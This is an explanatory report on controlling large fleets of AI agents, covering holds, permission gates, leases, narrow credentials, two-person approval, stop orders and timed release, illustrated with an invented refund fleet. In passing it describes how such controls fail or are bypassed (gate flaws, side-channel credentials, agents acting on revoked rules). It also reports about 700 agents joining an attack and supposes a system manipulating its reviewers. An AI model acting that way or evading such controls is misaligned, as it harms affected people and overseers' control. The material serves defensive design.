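# Holding Back, Releasing and Stopping Many AI Agents Together

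## What changes when many AI agents act together

An AI agent is an AI model together with the software that lets it use tools and take actions, such as searching a database, editing a file or sending a payment. Some organisations now run hundreds or thousands of agents at once. The people responsible for such a group need to hold it back until they have cleared it to act, release it at the right moment, and stop every agent if something goes wrong. Methods that work for one agent often fail for a thousand, partly because there are so many agents and partly because they depend on the same things.

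Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, defines an agent in *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) as a large language model that uses tools autonomously in a loop. The model only produces text. The surrounding software, or harness, reads that text, runs whichever tool the text names, and passes the result back to the model for the next step, until the task is done. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* points out that the harness determines which actions an agent can take. So if the harness is still running tools, the agent has not stopped, even if the model answers "I have stopped".

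An agent also needs credentials, meaning the passwords, keys or access tokens that other systems accept as proof of permission. A bank's payment system checks the credential and has no other information about the agent. Anyone who can withdraw the credential can therefore stop the payments, even if the agent keeps requesting them.

### From one model to a fleet

A trained model is a large file of numbers. Servers load the file and answer many requests in parallel, and each request carries its own instructions, task and record of work so far. If a thousand harnesses send requests to the same model, there are a thousand agents. They all have the same abilities and blind spots, but none can access another's working memory unless somebody connects them. One running copy of an agent is called an instance, and all the instances that one operator runs for related purposes are called a fleet.

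In August 2026, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering work at any one time on its most-used internal platform alone. The company reported this figure in a post that Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* summarised in September. Paying customers run smaller groups. Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code*, an announcement for its programming tool, promises "tens to hundreds of parallel subagents in a single session".

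Operators accept the extra trouble of running many agents together because the group can perform better than a single agent. In 2025 Anthropic found that one lead agent with several helpers beat a single agent by 90.2% on an internal research test, and that working in parallel cut the time for complex queries by up to 90%. The group processed about 15 times as much text as an ordinary chat. These results are weak evidence for the exact numbers, because Anthropic was testing its own product and has since replaced the models it used.

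An orchestrator is a program or agent that divides work among other agents, called its sub-agents. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of producing a financial report. Agent A, the orchestrator, sends Agent B to find news and company filings. Agent C extracts the revenue and income figures from the filings, Agent D runs code to analyse the trend, and Agent A writes the summary.

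The orchestrator in that example is an agent, but it can also be an ordinary script. Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows* compares the two. A lead agent decides turn by turn what happens next and supervises a handful of other agents, while a script fixes the order of work in advance and runs dozens to hundreds. The difference is considerable for an overseer, who can read a script before approving it but cannot read decisions a lead agent has not yet made. Even a script does not fix what each sub-agent does within its own task.

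Controls on the orchestrator, an obvious place for them, may not reach every agent. In the research system that Anthropic described in 2025, the lead agent waited for each set of sub-agents to finish and could not steer them in the meantime. An operator who sent a correction only to the lead agent would also have had to wait until those sub-agents finished.

Instances also have links that do not run through the orchestrator:

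- They usually share a model, so a flaw in the model is present in every instance.
- They work from common instructions. An ambiguous phrase that one agent might misread is there for all of them to misread.
- Shared storage, such as a database or a task list, turns one agent's wrong entry into another agent's input.
- If they all use one credential, the operator can cut them off with a single withdrawal, but any one of them can do everything the credential allows. Separate credentials limit the damage from each agent and leave the operator with many more withdrawals to make.
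- Timed actions depend on a clock. A server whose clock runs ten minutes fast will start its agents ten minutes early.

Most of these links help the operator and spread faults at the same time.

### An invented fleet of 1,000 agents

In a hypothetical example, an energy supplier has overcharged 400,000 customers and uses 1,000 instances of one model to refund them overnight. Of these, 800 are record agents, which correct balances and bank details for 500 customers each. The other 200 are payment agents, which send 2,000 refunds each. A script acts as the orchestrator, assigning customers to agents and keeping a shared list of finished work. A record agent must correct each customer's record before a payment agent sends that customer's refund.

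On Monday evening the fleet is held. All 1,000 instances are running and may read records and prepare changes, but they lack permission to write to the database or pay anyone. A held agent keeps running and can still do anything the hold does not cover.

Some ordinary products already use holds to save money on computing. When a Claude Code script starts several matching agents at once, the software holds all but the first until the first one's response begins, then releases the rest together so that they can reuse its computation. Anthropic caps this hold at five seconds by default. A hold that expires by itself is sensible for saving money, but it would be a serious mistake for the supplier's refunds, because if approval took longer than the limit, the refunds could go out without it.

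At 02:00 on Tuesday, with the finance director's approval on file, the supplier releases the fleet. A release is the authorised change that lets held agents act, and its trigger is the time, event or message that starts it. The record agents get write permission first. The payment agents then get permission to pay, but only for customers whose corrections are complete. One decision can start a lot of activity while still limiting what each agent may do. Similarly, a single "yes" in Claude Code can start a whole run, but each agent's tool calls still go through the session's permission checks.

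By 02:40 the bank is returning 3% of the refunds, compared with the supplier's usual 0.2%. The fleet moves into the escalated state, in which agents keep working under closer watch or with narrower permissions. Record agents carry on, staff inspect a sample of the returned refunds, and every refund above 200 euros waits for a person. Staff cannot inspect everything, and in large real deployments they inspect very little. Mint reports that one of Anthropic's monitoring systems flags roughly 100,000 records of agent activity a week for further automated review and passes about 50 of the most urgent to humans.

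At 03:05 the staff discover that record agents have been copying account numbers from the wrong column. The supplier stops the fleet by withdrawing its credentials and ending its processes. But refunds that the bank accepted at 03:04 may still arrive in the wrong accounts. Each of these refunds is an action in progress, meaning an instruction that an agent has already sent to another system and that can take effect after the agent stops. The supplier reaches a safe state, in which the stopped system does no further harm, only when it has dealt with those refunds too.

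### Why a group differs from one agent

Suppose each of the 800 record agents has a 1% chance of reading the wrong column on a given night. If their errors were independent, about eight agents would go wrong on average, and almost certainly fewer than a hundred. If either all the agents made the error or none did, the average would still be eight, but there would be a 1% chance that all 800 were wrong at once. A spot check of ten agents would find no errors on 99 nights out of 100, and on the other night the supplier would be sending money to strangers. Engineers use the term "common-cause failure" for a single fault that makes many parts fail in the same way at the same time.

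Real fleets fall somewhere between these extremes. Anthropic notes that agents make different decisions from run to run even with the same prompt. Copies of one model can still make the same mistake, though, and the best evidence on this comes from comparing different models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with one third if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In a second set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, against a chance level of about 13%. Models from the same developer picked the same wrong answer more often, and so did more accurate models, even when their developers and designs differed.

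If separately trained models share so many mistakes, copies of one model probably share more, but this is an inference because none of this evidence comes from identical copies. Kim and colleagues cite earlier work by Wu and others on single models, which found that the code a model writes varies less than the code it learned from, and that changing the prompt or the randomness setting did not fix this.

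Asking several models and going with the majority is a popular safeguard, but shared errors weaken it. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested this with 15 models on legal questions. The majority was right 84.3% of the time and the best single model 90.5%, although at least one of the 15 had the correct answer on 98.4% of the questions. When models failed, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Exam questions are quite different from bank transfers, but the supplier still should not expect much from having three copies of its payment agent vote on each refund. Asking the bank whether the name matches the account number would be a better check, because the answer would not come from the model.

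A second difference is the work that agents leave half done. If the supplier had never started, all 400,000 customers would be in the same position and it could try again the next night. After the stop at 03:05, some customers have a corrected record but no refund, and others have a refund that isn't marked as paid. If the supplier restarts the fleet from the shared list, the second group may be refunded twice. A milder form of the problem occurs in Claude Code, which restarts an agent that produces no output for too long. The agent starts again from the same prompt without the record of its first attempt, and Anthropic warns that "Files the stalled attempt already changed stay changed." A programmer can usually fix those files, but recovering money from a customer takes longer and may fail.

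Stopping one agent does not stop the others. In Claude Code's agent teams, according to Anthropic, "Teammates keep running" after an interruption. If a user stops one agent in a parallel group, the script continues with an empty result in that agent's place. Stopping the whole group also takes time. A stopped run stays on the user's screen while any of its processes are alive, and a second stop signals them again. Anthropic states that when an administrator turns the whole feature off, this prevents new runs but does not end a run already under way.

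Stopping every agent is hard simply because there are so many. Suppose a stop order reaches each of the 1,000 instances with 99.9% reliability, independently of the others. The chance that it reaches all of them is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%. On most nights at least one agent would keep working, and if it were a payment agent, it would have up to 2,000 customers left to pay. Withdrawing a shared credential blocks the payments without having to reach each agent, provided that the bank checks the credential at every payment.

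Agents in a fleet do not always run the same set of instructions. Long-running agents may be at any point in their work when a new version arrives, so Anthropic shifts work gradually from the old version to the new and keeps both running in the meantime. This protects unfinished tasks, but an urgent new rule, such as "do not pay accounts in this column", may apply to only part of the fleet for a while.

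Groups can also do things that tests of single agents do not predict. Tomašev and colleagues argue that harmful collective behaviour, such as collusion and failures of coordination, need not follow from the known properties of the individual agents. They are writing mainly about future networks of agents, but there is now a real case. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents that were meant to work separately took part in one attack on another company's systems. Homeland Security Newswire concludes that organisations should test whether agents working as a team will stop.

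### Two opposite errors

A fleet can fail by acting when it should be waiting or stopped, or by not acting when it should. If payment agents start at 01:50, before the release, that is premature action. If 150 of them stop at 03:05 and 50 go on paying, that is out-of-step action, in which part of a fleet acts while the rest is held, stopped or running different instructions. The supplier also fails if the release never reaches the fleet and customers miss refunds that the law requires by Tuesday, or if a false alarm stops all the agents halfway through.

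Reducing false alarms tends to increase missed warnings, and the reverse. Suppose the supplier lets any single agent's alarm stop the whole fleet, and each agent raises a false alarm once in 10,000 hours, or about once in 14 months of continuous running. With 1,000 independent agents, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 9.5% in any hour, and each one leaves a half-finished job behind. If the supplier instead requires 100 agents to raise the alarm before anything stops, false alarms become very rare, but a warning from the one agent that noticed the wrong column no longer stops the fleet.

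Published figures seldom show how an operator has struck this balance. Anthropic passes every action of its internal agents through a monitor before execution, and the monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions in August 2026, according to Mint. That is over 21,000 blocked decisions. The rate would look the same whether the monitor had caught nearly all the harmful actions or had missed many and blocked harmless ones instead. To find out which happened, someone would have to check samples of both the blocked and the allowed decisions.

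Whether wrongly holding back an action is worse than wrongly releasing it depends on the action. A refund that arrives a day late brings the supplier some complaints, while a refund to the wrong account may be impossible to recover, so payment agents should wait when in doubt. For a fleet that closes security holes during an attack, waiting could be the worse mistake. The supplier also needs different rules within its own fleet. A record agent's correction is easy to reverse if the database keeps the old value, so the supplier can release it on weaker evidence than it would want before sending money.

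## Holding agents back until they are cleared to act

The energy supplier could try to hold back its payment agents by writing "pay nobody before the release" into their instructions. That works only if every agent finds the sentence, reads it as the supplier meant it and follows it all evening. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) suggests that agents may not follow such an instruction. The study marked rules as revoked in five systems that store agents' long-term memory, and none withheld the revoked rules in every case. Agents then took unsafe actions based on those rules, even when the prompt expressly prohibited it.

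Under a stronger hold, an agent can request any action, but requests made before its release have no effect. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) argues that the record of what an agent may do must be kept in lasting storage outside the prompt. The supplier could use a single database entry, "released: no", which staff can change but agents cannot.

### Permission that is off by default

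*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) notes that an agent typically has access to all its tools, whether the task requires them or not. Under default-off permission, by contrast, an agent can do nothing until someone grants it a permission by name. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system for authorising agents' actions that, by default, denies any tool its policy does not list.

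The default matters most when somebody forgets to write a rule. Suppose the supplier connects a new tool for closing customer accounts, and nobody writes one for it. If permission is off by default, no agent can close an account, but if it is on, all 1,000 can, and the supplier may not know accounts have been closed until customers report it.

An agent can see a tool it has no permission to use. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, distinguish the tools an agent can call from the effects it has authority to produce. They also distinguish a grant, which gives an agent part of somebody's authority under stated conditions, from an approval, in which a person explicitly confirms a sensitive operation. The payment agents might have a grant to "refund these customers the sums owed, after the release", and could also need an approval for a refund of 9,000 euros.

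### A gate between the request and the tool

A gate is a program that receives each of an agent's requests and decides whether to pass it on. When a payment agent tries to send a refund, the steps could be these:

1. The model writes a request, such as 84 euros to a certain account for a certain customer.
2. The harness sends the request to the gate, because it has no direct connection to the bank.
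3. The gate looks up whether the supplier has released the fleet and whether this agent may send refunds.
4. The gate compares the details with the supplier's own records. The customer's correction must be complete, the amount and account must match, and no earlier refund may have the same reference.
5. The gate allows the request, denies it or passes it to a person, and records the decision.
6. If the answer is "allow", the gate adds the bank credential and forwards the request.

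*Before the Tool Call* (2026) describes a design with the same three possible answers. No AI model takes part in the decision, so the same request under the same rules always gets the same answer. In *AgentCap* (2026), a policy engine issues a token for a proposed call, and a gateway checks the token before forwarding the call. The policy can allow a payment that the user asked for and still reject a recipient that an attacker planted in a document the agent read.

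Common software often leaves out the fourth step. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) examined the public code of three toolkits for building agents: LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All three control which tools an agent can see, but none checks by default whether the values in a call are allowed. An agent with a refund tool could therefore request any amount for any account, as long as the request was correctly formatted. Developers can add the missing check, and Stripe's remote service may make checks that the audit did not cover.

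Mellafe Zuvic's gate, ScopeGate, refuses unlisted tools, unlisted accounts, amounts outside a set range and payments without a reference that guards against repeats. An early version rejected any amount above the ceiling, but it let through the special computer value "not a number", which never counts as above anything. The corrected version accepts only real numbers within the range. In tests, the gate stopped all 48 prepared attempts to bypass it and all 29 unauthorised attempts by a model that was told why earlier attempts were refused. These tests were small and were run by the gate's designer. Even if the 29 attempts counted as independent trials, a gate that failed on almost 10% of attempts would still stop all 29 about one time in twenty.

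The gate's location matters too. aiAuthZ treats the computer that runs the agent as untrusted and keeps the rules and secrets on a separate computer, where the agent has no credentials to read or change them. Mellafe Zuvic points out that a gate protects only if every call that can have an effect passes through it. If the supplier's payment agents also had a web browser and a password for the bank's website, they could make payments without going through the gate.

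Running many agents also creates a timing problem. Suppose the supplier caps the night's refunds, 100 euros remain under the cap, and two payment agents each ask to send 100 euros. If the gate checks both requests before it records either, both will pass. The gate has to check the balance and reserve the money in one indivisible step. Zhou and Zhang's Bounded Agents system tracks such budgets, and its guarantee assumes that it decides on requests one at a time. If 1,000 agents each act every five seconds, the system must make 200 decisions a second, which leaves five milliseconds for each.

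### Narrow credentials for each agent

A gate does little good if the agent holds a bank credential that works without the gate. According to *Agent Authenticator* (2026), today's agents get credentials that cover a broad range of actions and work for anyone who has a copy. The paper proposes keeping keys inside a piece of hardware and having a person sign a narrow mandate. aiAuthZ keeps the secrets on the gate's computer.

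A narrow credential for one of the supplier's payment agents would let it issue only refunds, only to its own 2,000 customers, and only on that one night. If the agent went wrong, it would have no access to the other 398,000 customers' money. Separate identities would also let the supplier hold one agent while the other 199 carry on, and trace each request to the agent that made it. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular similarly recommends giving each agent an identity separate from that of the person who launched it, with permissions specific to its task.

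### Approval by two people

Some actions are serious enough that they should require more than one person's approval. The two-person rule in the US Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* requires at least two people to be present whenever anyone has authorised access to a nuclear weapon. Each must have passed security screening, know the task and be able to detect an incorrect or unauthorised action. *Two-man rule* (Wellerstein, 2018) cites a physical form of the rule in the Titan II missile, which would launch only if two keys were turned at the same time, in switches too far apart for one person to turn both.

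In software, the gate can wait for approvals from two different people's accounts. It should reject a second approval from an agent that works for the first person, since that person would then control both approvals. The approvers' knowledge of the task also matters. The supplier's finance director can judge whether the total looks right, but a database engineer is much more likely to notice that the account numbers come from the wrong column, an error that two finance directors would probably both miss.

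An approval should also cover one exact action. Zhou and Zhang describe SUDP, a system that ties a user's approval to a standard description of the operation. A separate custodian holds the credential and carries out only the operation that matches that description. If someone changed the refund list after the finance director had approved it, the approval would no longer match. Approvals also need an end date, because they can outlast the circumstances that justified them. *When Consent Outlives Context* (2026) found this in a study of eight agents in production use.

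Requiring two approvals for every refund would take the supplier too much time. At 30 seconds per refund, each reviewer would need about 3,300 hours to check all 400,000. Tomašev and colleagues warn that agents could take too many actions for people to verify in practice, and that a highly capable system might deliberately overwhelm or manipulate the reviewers. The supplier would do better to require two-person approval only for the release itself, changes to the gate's rules and unusually large refunds.

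### Leases: permission that runs out

Suppose the link between the supplier's control room and its fleet breaks at 03:00, but the agents, the gate beside them and the bank can still reach one another. Staff cannot send a new order, so if permission lasts until somebody withdraws it, the agents will keep paying throughout the break. A lease is a permission that expires unless it is renewed, so a long enough loss of contact puts the fleet back on hold.

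Gray and Cheriton first stated the idea in full in *Leases* (1989), though for a different purpose. Workstations kept local copies of files from a central server, and a copy could go out of date unnoticed. Under a lease of, say, ten seconds, the server let no one change the file during that time without the workstation's approval. If the workstation crashed or lost contact, the server could safely allow the change once the lease expired, without having to reach the workstation.

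An operator can use the same reasoning for agents. If the lease lasts L seconds and the clocks may disagree by e seconds, an agent that loses contact just after a renewal can act for at most L + e seconds more. For N agents that each act once every a seconds, the number of further actions is:

N × (L + e) / a

With 1,000 agents, a lease of 60 seconds, a clock error of 2 seconds and one action every 5 seconds, this comes to 1,000 × 62 / 5 = 12,400 actions. Each agent would take 12 or 13 of them. In the supplier's fleet, where a fifth of the agents make payments, about 2,480 of these actions would be refunds.

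Only some clock errors are dangerous. As Gray and Cheriton explain, a slow clock at the leaseholder lets it keep using an expired lease, and a fast clock at the server makes the server treat the lease as expired too early. At the supplier, a fast clock in the control room might lead staff to start correcting refunds by hand while agents were still sending them. The opposite errors only end leases early and cause extra renewals.

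*A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents* (2026) applies leases to agents on supercomputers and handles clock error conservatively. Each computer regularly sends a heartbeat, a signed message that shows it is still running, and receives a new lease if the heartbeat is healthy. The computer counts the lease from the moment it sent the heartbeat and subtracts a safety margin, so a slow network can only shorten the usable time.

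An operator should not assume that an agent will respect an expired lease, as Gray and Cheriton could assume of ordinary software, so the gate or the bank has to check the expiry time. Even with this check, the lease limits only new requests. It does not recall an action already in progress, such as a refund that the bank accepted one second before the expiry.

#### What a short lease costs

With a shorter lease, agents take fewer actions after losing contact, but the fleet depends more on the service that renews leases. The table uses the same 1,000 agents and assumes each one renews its lease whenever a third of it has passed. The last column ignores clock error.

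| Lease | Most further actions after loss of contact | Renewals per second | Renewal outage that can start to halt agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 2,400 | 300 | About 7 seconds |
| 60 seconds | 12,400 | 50 | 40 seconds |
| 10 minutes | 120,400 | 5 | 400 seconds |

If the renewal service fails for 90 seconds, a fleet of 1,000 agents on ten-minute leases keeps working. On 60-second leases, all 1,000 halt and leave work half-finished, although nothing is wrong with any of them. A service that is available 99.9% of the time is still down for about 43 minutes a month.

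Operators can reduce these false halts without lengthening the lease much. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026), a proposed standard for reporting which agents are running, treats an agent as unreachable after 2.5 heartbeat intervals without a message, which allows for one lost message plus some network delay. The supercomputer design has several coordinators, any of which can submit a renewal, so the fleet does not depend on a single machine.

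One renewal can also cover many agents. For files that many workstations used and few people changed, Gray and Cheriton proposed a regular broadcast that renewed everyone's leases. To change a file, the server left it out of the next broadcast and waited for its leases to expire. The supplier could renew all 1,000 agents this way and hold the payment agents by leaving them out. Yin, Alvisi and colleagues simulated web traffic in *Using Leases to Support Server-Driven Consistency in Large-Scale Systems* and found that leases over groups of objects could cut the messages at servers by 40%. However, a fault in a shared broadcast halts the whole fleet at once.

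No single lease length is best for every system. In Gray and Cheriton's file system, a ten-second lease cut checking traffic to 10% of what checking at every use would have produced, and longer leases reduced it little further. That result depends on how often people opened files in 1989. For agents, the operator would have to derive L from the number of wrong actions it can tolerate.

#### Counting actions and limiting sub-agents

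A lease allows more harm when agents act faster. If the 1,000 agents acted every second, the 60-second lease would allow 62,000 further actions. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (2026) proposes a permission that covers a fixed number of operations. With a budget of three operations each, 1,000 agents could carry out at most 3,000 more, however fast they worked. But they would have to get permission again after every third operation, which would slow a healthy fleet considerably. If the budget had no time limit, an idle agent could also use what remained of it a week later. An operator can set both limits and end the permission at whichever comes first.

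Sub-agents need a further rule. If an orchestrator with a 60-second lease could give each sub-agent a fresh 60 seconds, and sub-agents could do the same for their own helpers, agents could keep getting permission to act long after the operator had lost contact. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) prevents this by requiring a sub-agent's permission to expire no later than its parent's. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) describes work by Deochake and others in which a sub-agent's credentials expire within a known time once its parent stops sending heartbeats.

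### Failing closed and failing open

A gate can crash, lose its connection or receive a request it cannot interpret. It fails closed if it then refuses requests, and fails open if it lets them through. *KAIJU* (2026) describes a gate that fails closed. The gate can ask an outside service about a particular request, and it denies the request when it cannot reach that service. The gate in *Before the Tool Call* likewise denies every request when the rules are unavailable or the agent's credentials have expired.

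By contrast, the later version of the Andrew file system, which Gray and Cheriton discuss, let other people change a file even when the server could not reach a workstation that held a copy. That workstation might then go on using its old copy. Workstations checked in with the server every ten minutes to limit how long this lasted. Someone editing a document may well prefer an occasional old copy to a file that nobody can save.

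Failing closed suits actions that are hard to undo and can wait, such as payments, deletions, messages to customers and changes to the gate's own rules. Failing open suits work where failing to act does more harm than acting wrongly. Suppose the energy supplier also has agents that forward gas leak reports to a repair crew. If their gate breaks down, sending the crew on a few unnecessary call-outs is better than leaving a leak report in a queue until morning. The supplier should still let only that one action through, keep a record of it and set a time limit, because a gate that allows everything when it breaks gives an attacker a reason to break it.

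### Permissive action links

Nuclear weapons were an early and extreme case of the same conflict. They had to work when the president ordered their use and at no other time, which insiders call the "always/never rule", according to the Department of Defense. A device called a permissive action link prevents a nuclear weapon from being armed or launched until someone enters a set code.

In the early 1960s the United States kept many nuclear weapons in Europe, some of them assigned to allied forces. The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962) records President Kennedy's decision to obtain the locks for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, for American and allied forces alike. An attached memorandum from his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, lists four purposes that such a lock might serve, in order of increasing difficulty:

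- to stop a mentally disturbed individual from using a weapon;
- to meet the legal and political requirements of American control;
- to prevent unauthorised use by American or allied forces during high tension or combat;
- to make a weapon useless to a group or foreign power that seized it by force.

Wiesner thought that existing measures already met the first purpose, at least in part, and that the fourth needed further development. He recommended that the president decide how widely to fit the locks based on which purpose he wanted them to serve.

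Military commanders had resisted the locks because they feared the weapons would be less ready for use. They had reason to, since a permissive action link fails closed. Wiesner acknowledged that a weapon would not work if the code failed to arrive from a higher headquarters, which he called "a communication and management problem". Holding the code at a distant headquarters gave firmer control but relied more on communications. In an emergency, headquarters could give the code to the American custodian with the unit, which would restore the weapon's earlier readiness but also the weaker control that existed before the lock.

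An operator of agents must similarly choose who holds the credential that releases a fleet. If the orchestrator always has a copy, the release is quick, but the hold is only as reliable as the orchestrator. If two people in different offices hold it, one missed phone call may delay the refunds. The comparison is limited because nuclear forces may go decades without a real order to use a weapon, while the supplier may release agents every night, and people who approve something every night tend to stop reading it.

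### Sandboxes and checks before agents deal with others

Agents increasingly send requests to other organisations' agents, and a hold that covers only payments does not stop these exchanges. Tomašev and colleagues propose that each agent should run in its own sandbox, a closed computing environment that limits what the agent can reach. The agent could interact with other agents only after passing local safety checks. It would get outside data through approved connections instead of directly from the web.

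Under their proposal, each agent would also need a cryptographic identity, in effect a signature that others cannot forge, before it could enter a shared market. A central register would link this identity to the owner's verified legal identity. The same requirement would apply to agents that other agents create. Each agent would register a role, such as "data analyst", which would determine the tools it could use and the data it could read.

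Suppose one of the supplier's payment agents asks the bank's agent why a refund came back. The bank's agent could first confirm that the request comes from the supplier and that the payment agent's role covers such questions. It should then check each later request separately. Zhou and Zhang describe a system, SAGA, that separates permission to contact an agent from permission for later requests. Without this separation, a payment agent allowed to ask about a returned refund might go on to change the account details.

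Tomašev and colleagues do not report a trial of this design. They accept that it may not be possible to contain an individual agent completely. They also see a conflict that no gate removes, because agents are valuable for their ability to affect the outside world, and every connection that gives them this ability is a possible route for harm.

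## Releasing many agents at the same moment

When the finance director approves the refunds, 1,000 agents are on hold across many servers, and each needs a trigger to release it. The trigger can be a set time, an observed event or a message from the operator. All three work well under normal conditions, but they differ in what happens when a clock is wrong, a connection drops or someone changes their mind at the last minute.

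Some requirements apply to every trigger. The gate should accept a trigger only from an authenticated source, so that neither an agent nor an outsider can start the fleet. A log should record who set the trigger and when it took effect. Staff should be able to cancel a trigger until it takes effect, and they should have a list of all pending triggers. If an agent has a pending trigger that is not on the list, the supplier should keep that agent on hold.

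### Time, event and message triggers

With a time trigger, such as "start at 02:00 on Tuesday", every agent needs the agreed time and an accurate clock. No message has to get through at 02:00, so a network fault then cannot delay the start. But agents whose clocks run fast will start early, and a local time can be ambiguous. In much of Europe, 02:00 comes twice on the last Sunday of October, so the instruction should use UTC, the world time standard.

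The weak point of a time trigger is that it is hard to cancel. If the director withdraws approval at 01:55, staff have five minutes to reach every agent, and any agent they miss will start. The supplier can avoid this by having the gate check both that it is past 02:00 and that the approval is still on file. Staff then only have to withdraw the approval to cancel the release.

With an event trigger, such as "start paying when all corrections are complete", agents need an exact definition of the event and a reliable way to observe it. Lamport, Shostak and Pease point out in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982) that computers can read different values from the same working source if they read it while it is changing. Suppose 200 payment agents check the number of finished corrections just as a record agent writes the last of 400,000. Some will read 400,000 and start, while others will read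 399,999 and wait.

It is safer for one program to observe the event and write a single decision that all agents read. If that program makes a mistake, though, every agent will act on it. For important inputs, Lamport and colleagues recommend several separate sources and a procedure for the computers to agree on one value. Staff cannot undo an event, so to cancel this kind of release, they have to remove the rule that links the event to the release before the event happens.

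With a message trigger, every agent (or the gate in front of it) must be able to verify that a release came from an authorized sender. Messages can be lost, delayed, duplicated or forged. A digital signature protects against forgery, but it does not stop an old, genuine message from starting the fleet again the next night. To prevent this, each release needs a unique number and an expiry time.

Numbering the messages also helps with cancelling. If the supplier sends release 47 and then cancellation 48, an agent that receives 48 first can ignore 47 when it arrives. An agent that receives only 47 will go ahead, unless the gate has received the cancellation and refuses the agent's requests.

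### The two generals problem

When messages can be lost, confirmations cannot guarantee a simultaneous start, even if each agent confirms that it has the release and none acts until all have confirmed. Halpern and Moses (1990) show why in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, using a puzzle that the computer scientist Jim Gray introduced in 1978.

Two divisions of an army are camped on two hills, with the enemy in the valley between them. If both attack together they will win, but if only one attacks it will lose. Neither general will attack without being sure the other will too. They can communicate only by a messenger, who normally takes an hour and may be captured on the way.

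General A sends General B the message "attack at dawn", and it arrives. A does not know that it arrived, so A will not attack yet. B therefore sends a confirmation, which also arrives. But B does not know that it arrived, and B knows that A will not attack without it. If A confirms the confirmation, A is again unsure whether the last message arrived.

The proof works backwards from any plan that is supposed to succeed, such as one that guarantees a joint attack after ten delivered messages. Whoever sent the tenth message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since the plan guarantees that both generals attack or neither does, the other general must attack even if the tenth message never came. So nine messages are enough. The same argument removes the ninth, the eighth and all the others, until B has to attack without having heard of the plan. The generals can therefore never attack,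 even if every message arrives.

What they lack is common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. If E stands for "everyone in the group knows that" and C for common knowledge, then for a fact p:

C p = E p and E E p and E E E p and so on

Halpern and Moses prove that generals who are guaranteed to attack together must have common knowledge of the attack. Each delivered message adds at most one level of E ("everyone knows"), so no finite number of messages is enough. *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action* (2016) states that if agents are to act simultaneously, any condition their action requires must also be common knowledge among them. At the supplier, one such condition would be the finance director's approval.

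Halpern and Moses show that when a channel may lose messages, using it cannot make anything common knowledge that would not have become so without any messages. The same holds if every message eventually arrives but there is no limit on how long it takes. When messages may be lost, no plan can guarantee that if one general attacks, the other ever will, even if they need not attack at the same time. A more capable AI model would not get round these results, because they depend on what information reaches each party and not on how well it reasons.

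The supplier needs much less than the generals do. If one payment agent starts alone, it sends its refunds and other customers wait a little longer, which is less serious than a general losing his division by attacking alone. The supplier needs a guarantee that no agent acts before the release, and a high probability that each one starts soon after it. Both are possible as long as an agent that hears nothing stays on hold.

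### What known delays and good clocks allow

Halpern and Moses next consider a channel between two computers that never loses a message but delivers each one either immediately or after exactly d seconds. The receiver cannot tell which. Each further level of "I know that you know" takes another d seconds, so the two computers never reach common knowledge. If both knew that the delay was always exactly d seconds, they would have common knowledge d seconds after the message left, however long d was.

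A shared clock also solves the problem. The sender writes the sending time into the message, and once d seconds have passed, both sides know that it must have arrived. Real clocks never agree perfectly, but an operator can allow for the difference. If a message leaves at time s, takes at most d seconds, and any two clocks differ by at most e seconds, the earliest safe starting time is:

T = s + d + e

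Every agent has the message by the time its own clock shows T, and they all start within e seconds of one another.

Suppose the supplier sends its release at 01:59:30, messages take at most 20 seconds, and the clocks agree to within 2 seconds. The earliest safe start is 01:59:52, so a start at 02:00:00 leaves 8 seconds to spare, and all 1,000 agents begin within 2 seconds of one another. The last safe moment to cancel is 01:59:38, 22 seconds before the start. A later cancellation may reach some agents after they have started, and staff would then have to stop them.

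All this depends on a limit on message delay, which ordinary networks seldom guarantee. If one message takes 40 seconds, its agent learns at 02:00:10 that it should have started ten seconds earlier. The supplier needs a rule for late messages. An agent handling refunds could check with the gate that the release still stands, then start late. If starting late could do harm, the agent should stay on hold and report the missed start. Halpern and Moses prove that if no limit can be put on the delay, messages cannot guarantee that agents will act within any fixed time window.

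### How often every agent gets the message

If a release message reaches each of 1,000 agents independently with probability 0.999, it has about a 37% chance of reaching all of them, as with the stop order in the earlier example. On about 63% of nights, at least one agent stays on hold, although on average only one agent a night misses the message.

Sending the release again helps a great deal if the losses are independent. An agent then misses all three attempts with probability 0.001 × 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a billion. The last column of the table adds a fault that blocks every attempt to every agent on one night in 1,000, such as an expired certificate that makes all agents reject the supplier's signature.

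| Attempts | Chance that a given agent misses all of them | All 1,000 receive the release, independent losses only | All 1,000 receive it, with the shared fault added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 36.8% | 36.7% |
| 2 | 1 in 1 million | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| 3 | 1 in 1 billion | 99.9999% | 99.9% |

If losses are independent, the chance that any agent misses the release after three attempts is one in a million. The shared fault makes that chance about 1,000 times larger, and more attempts would not reduce it. The failure is also worse, because the whole fleet stays on hold rather than one agent. Only an attempt that avoids the shared fault, for example by using a second network or a separately issued certificate, can raise the chance of success above 99.9%.

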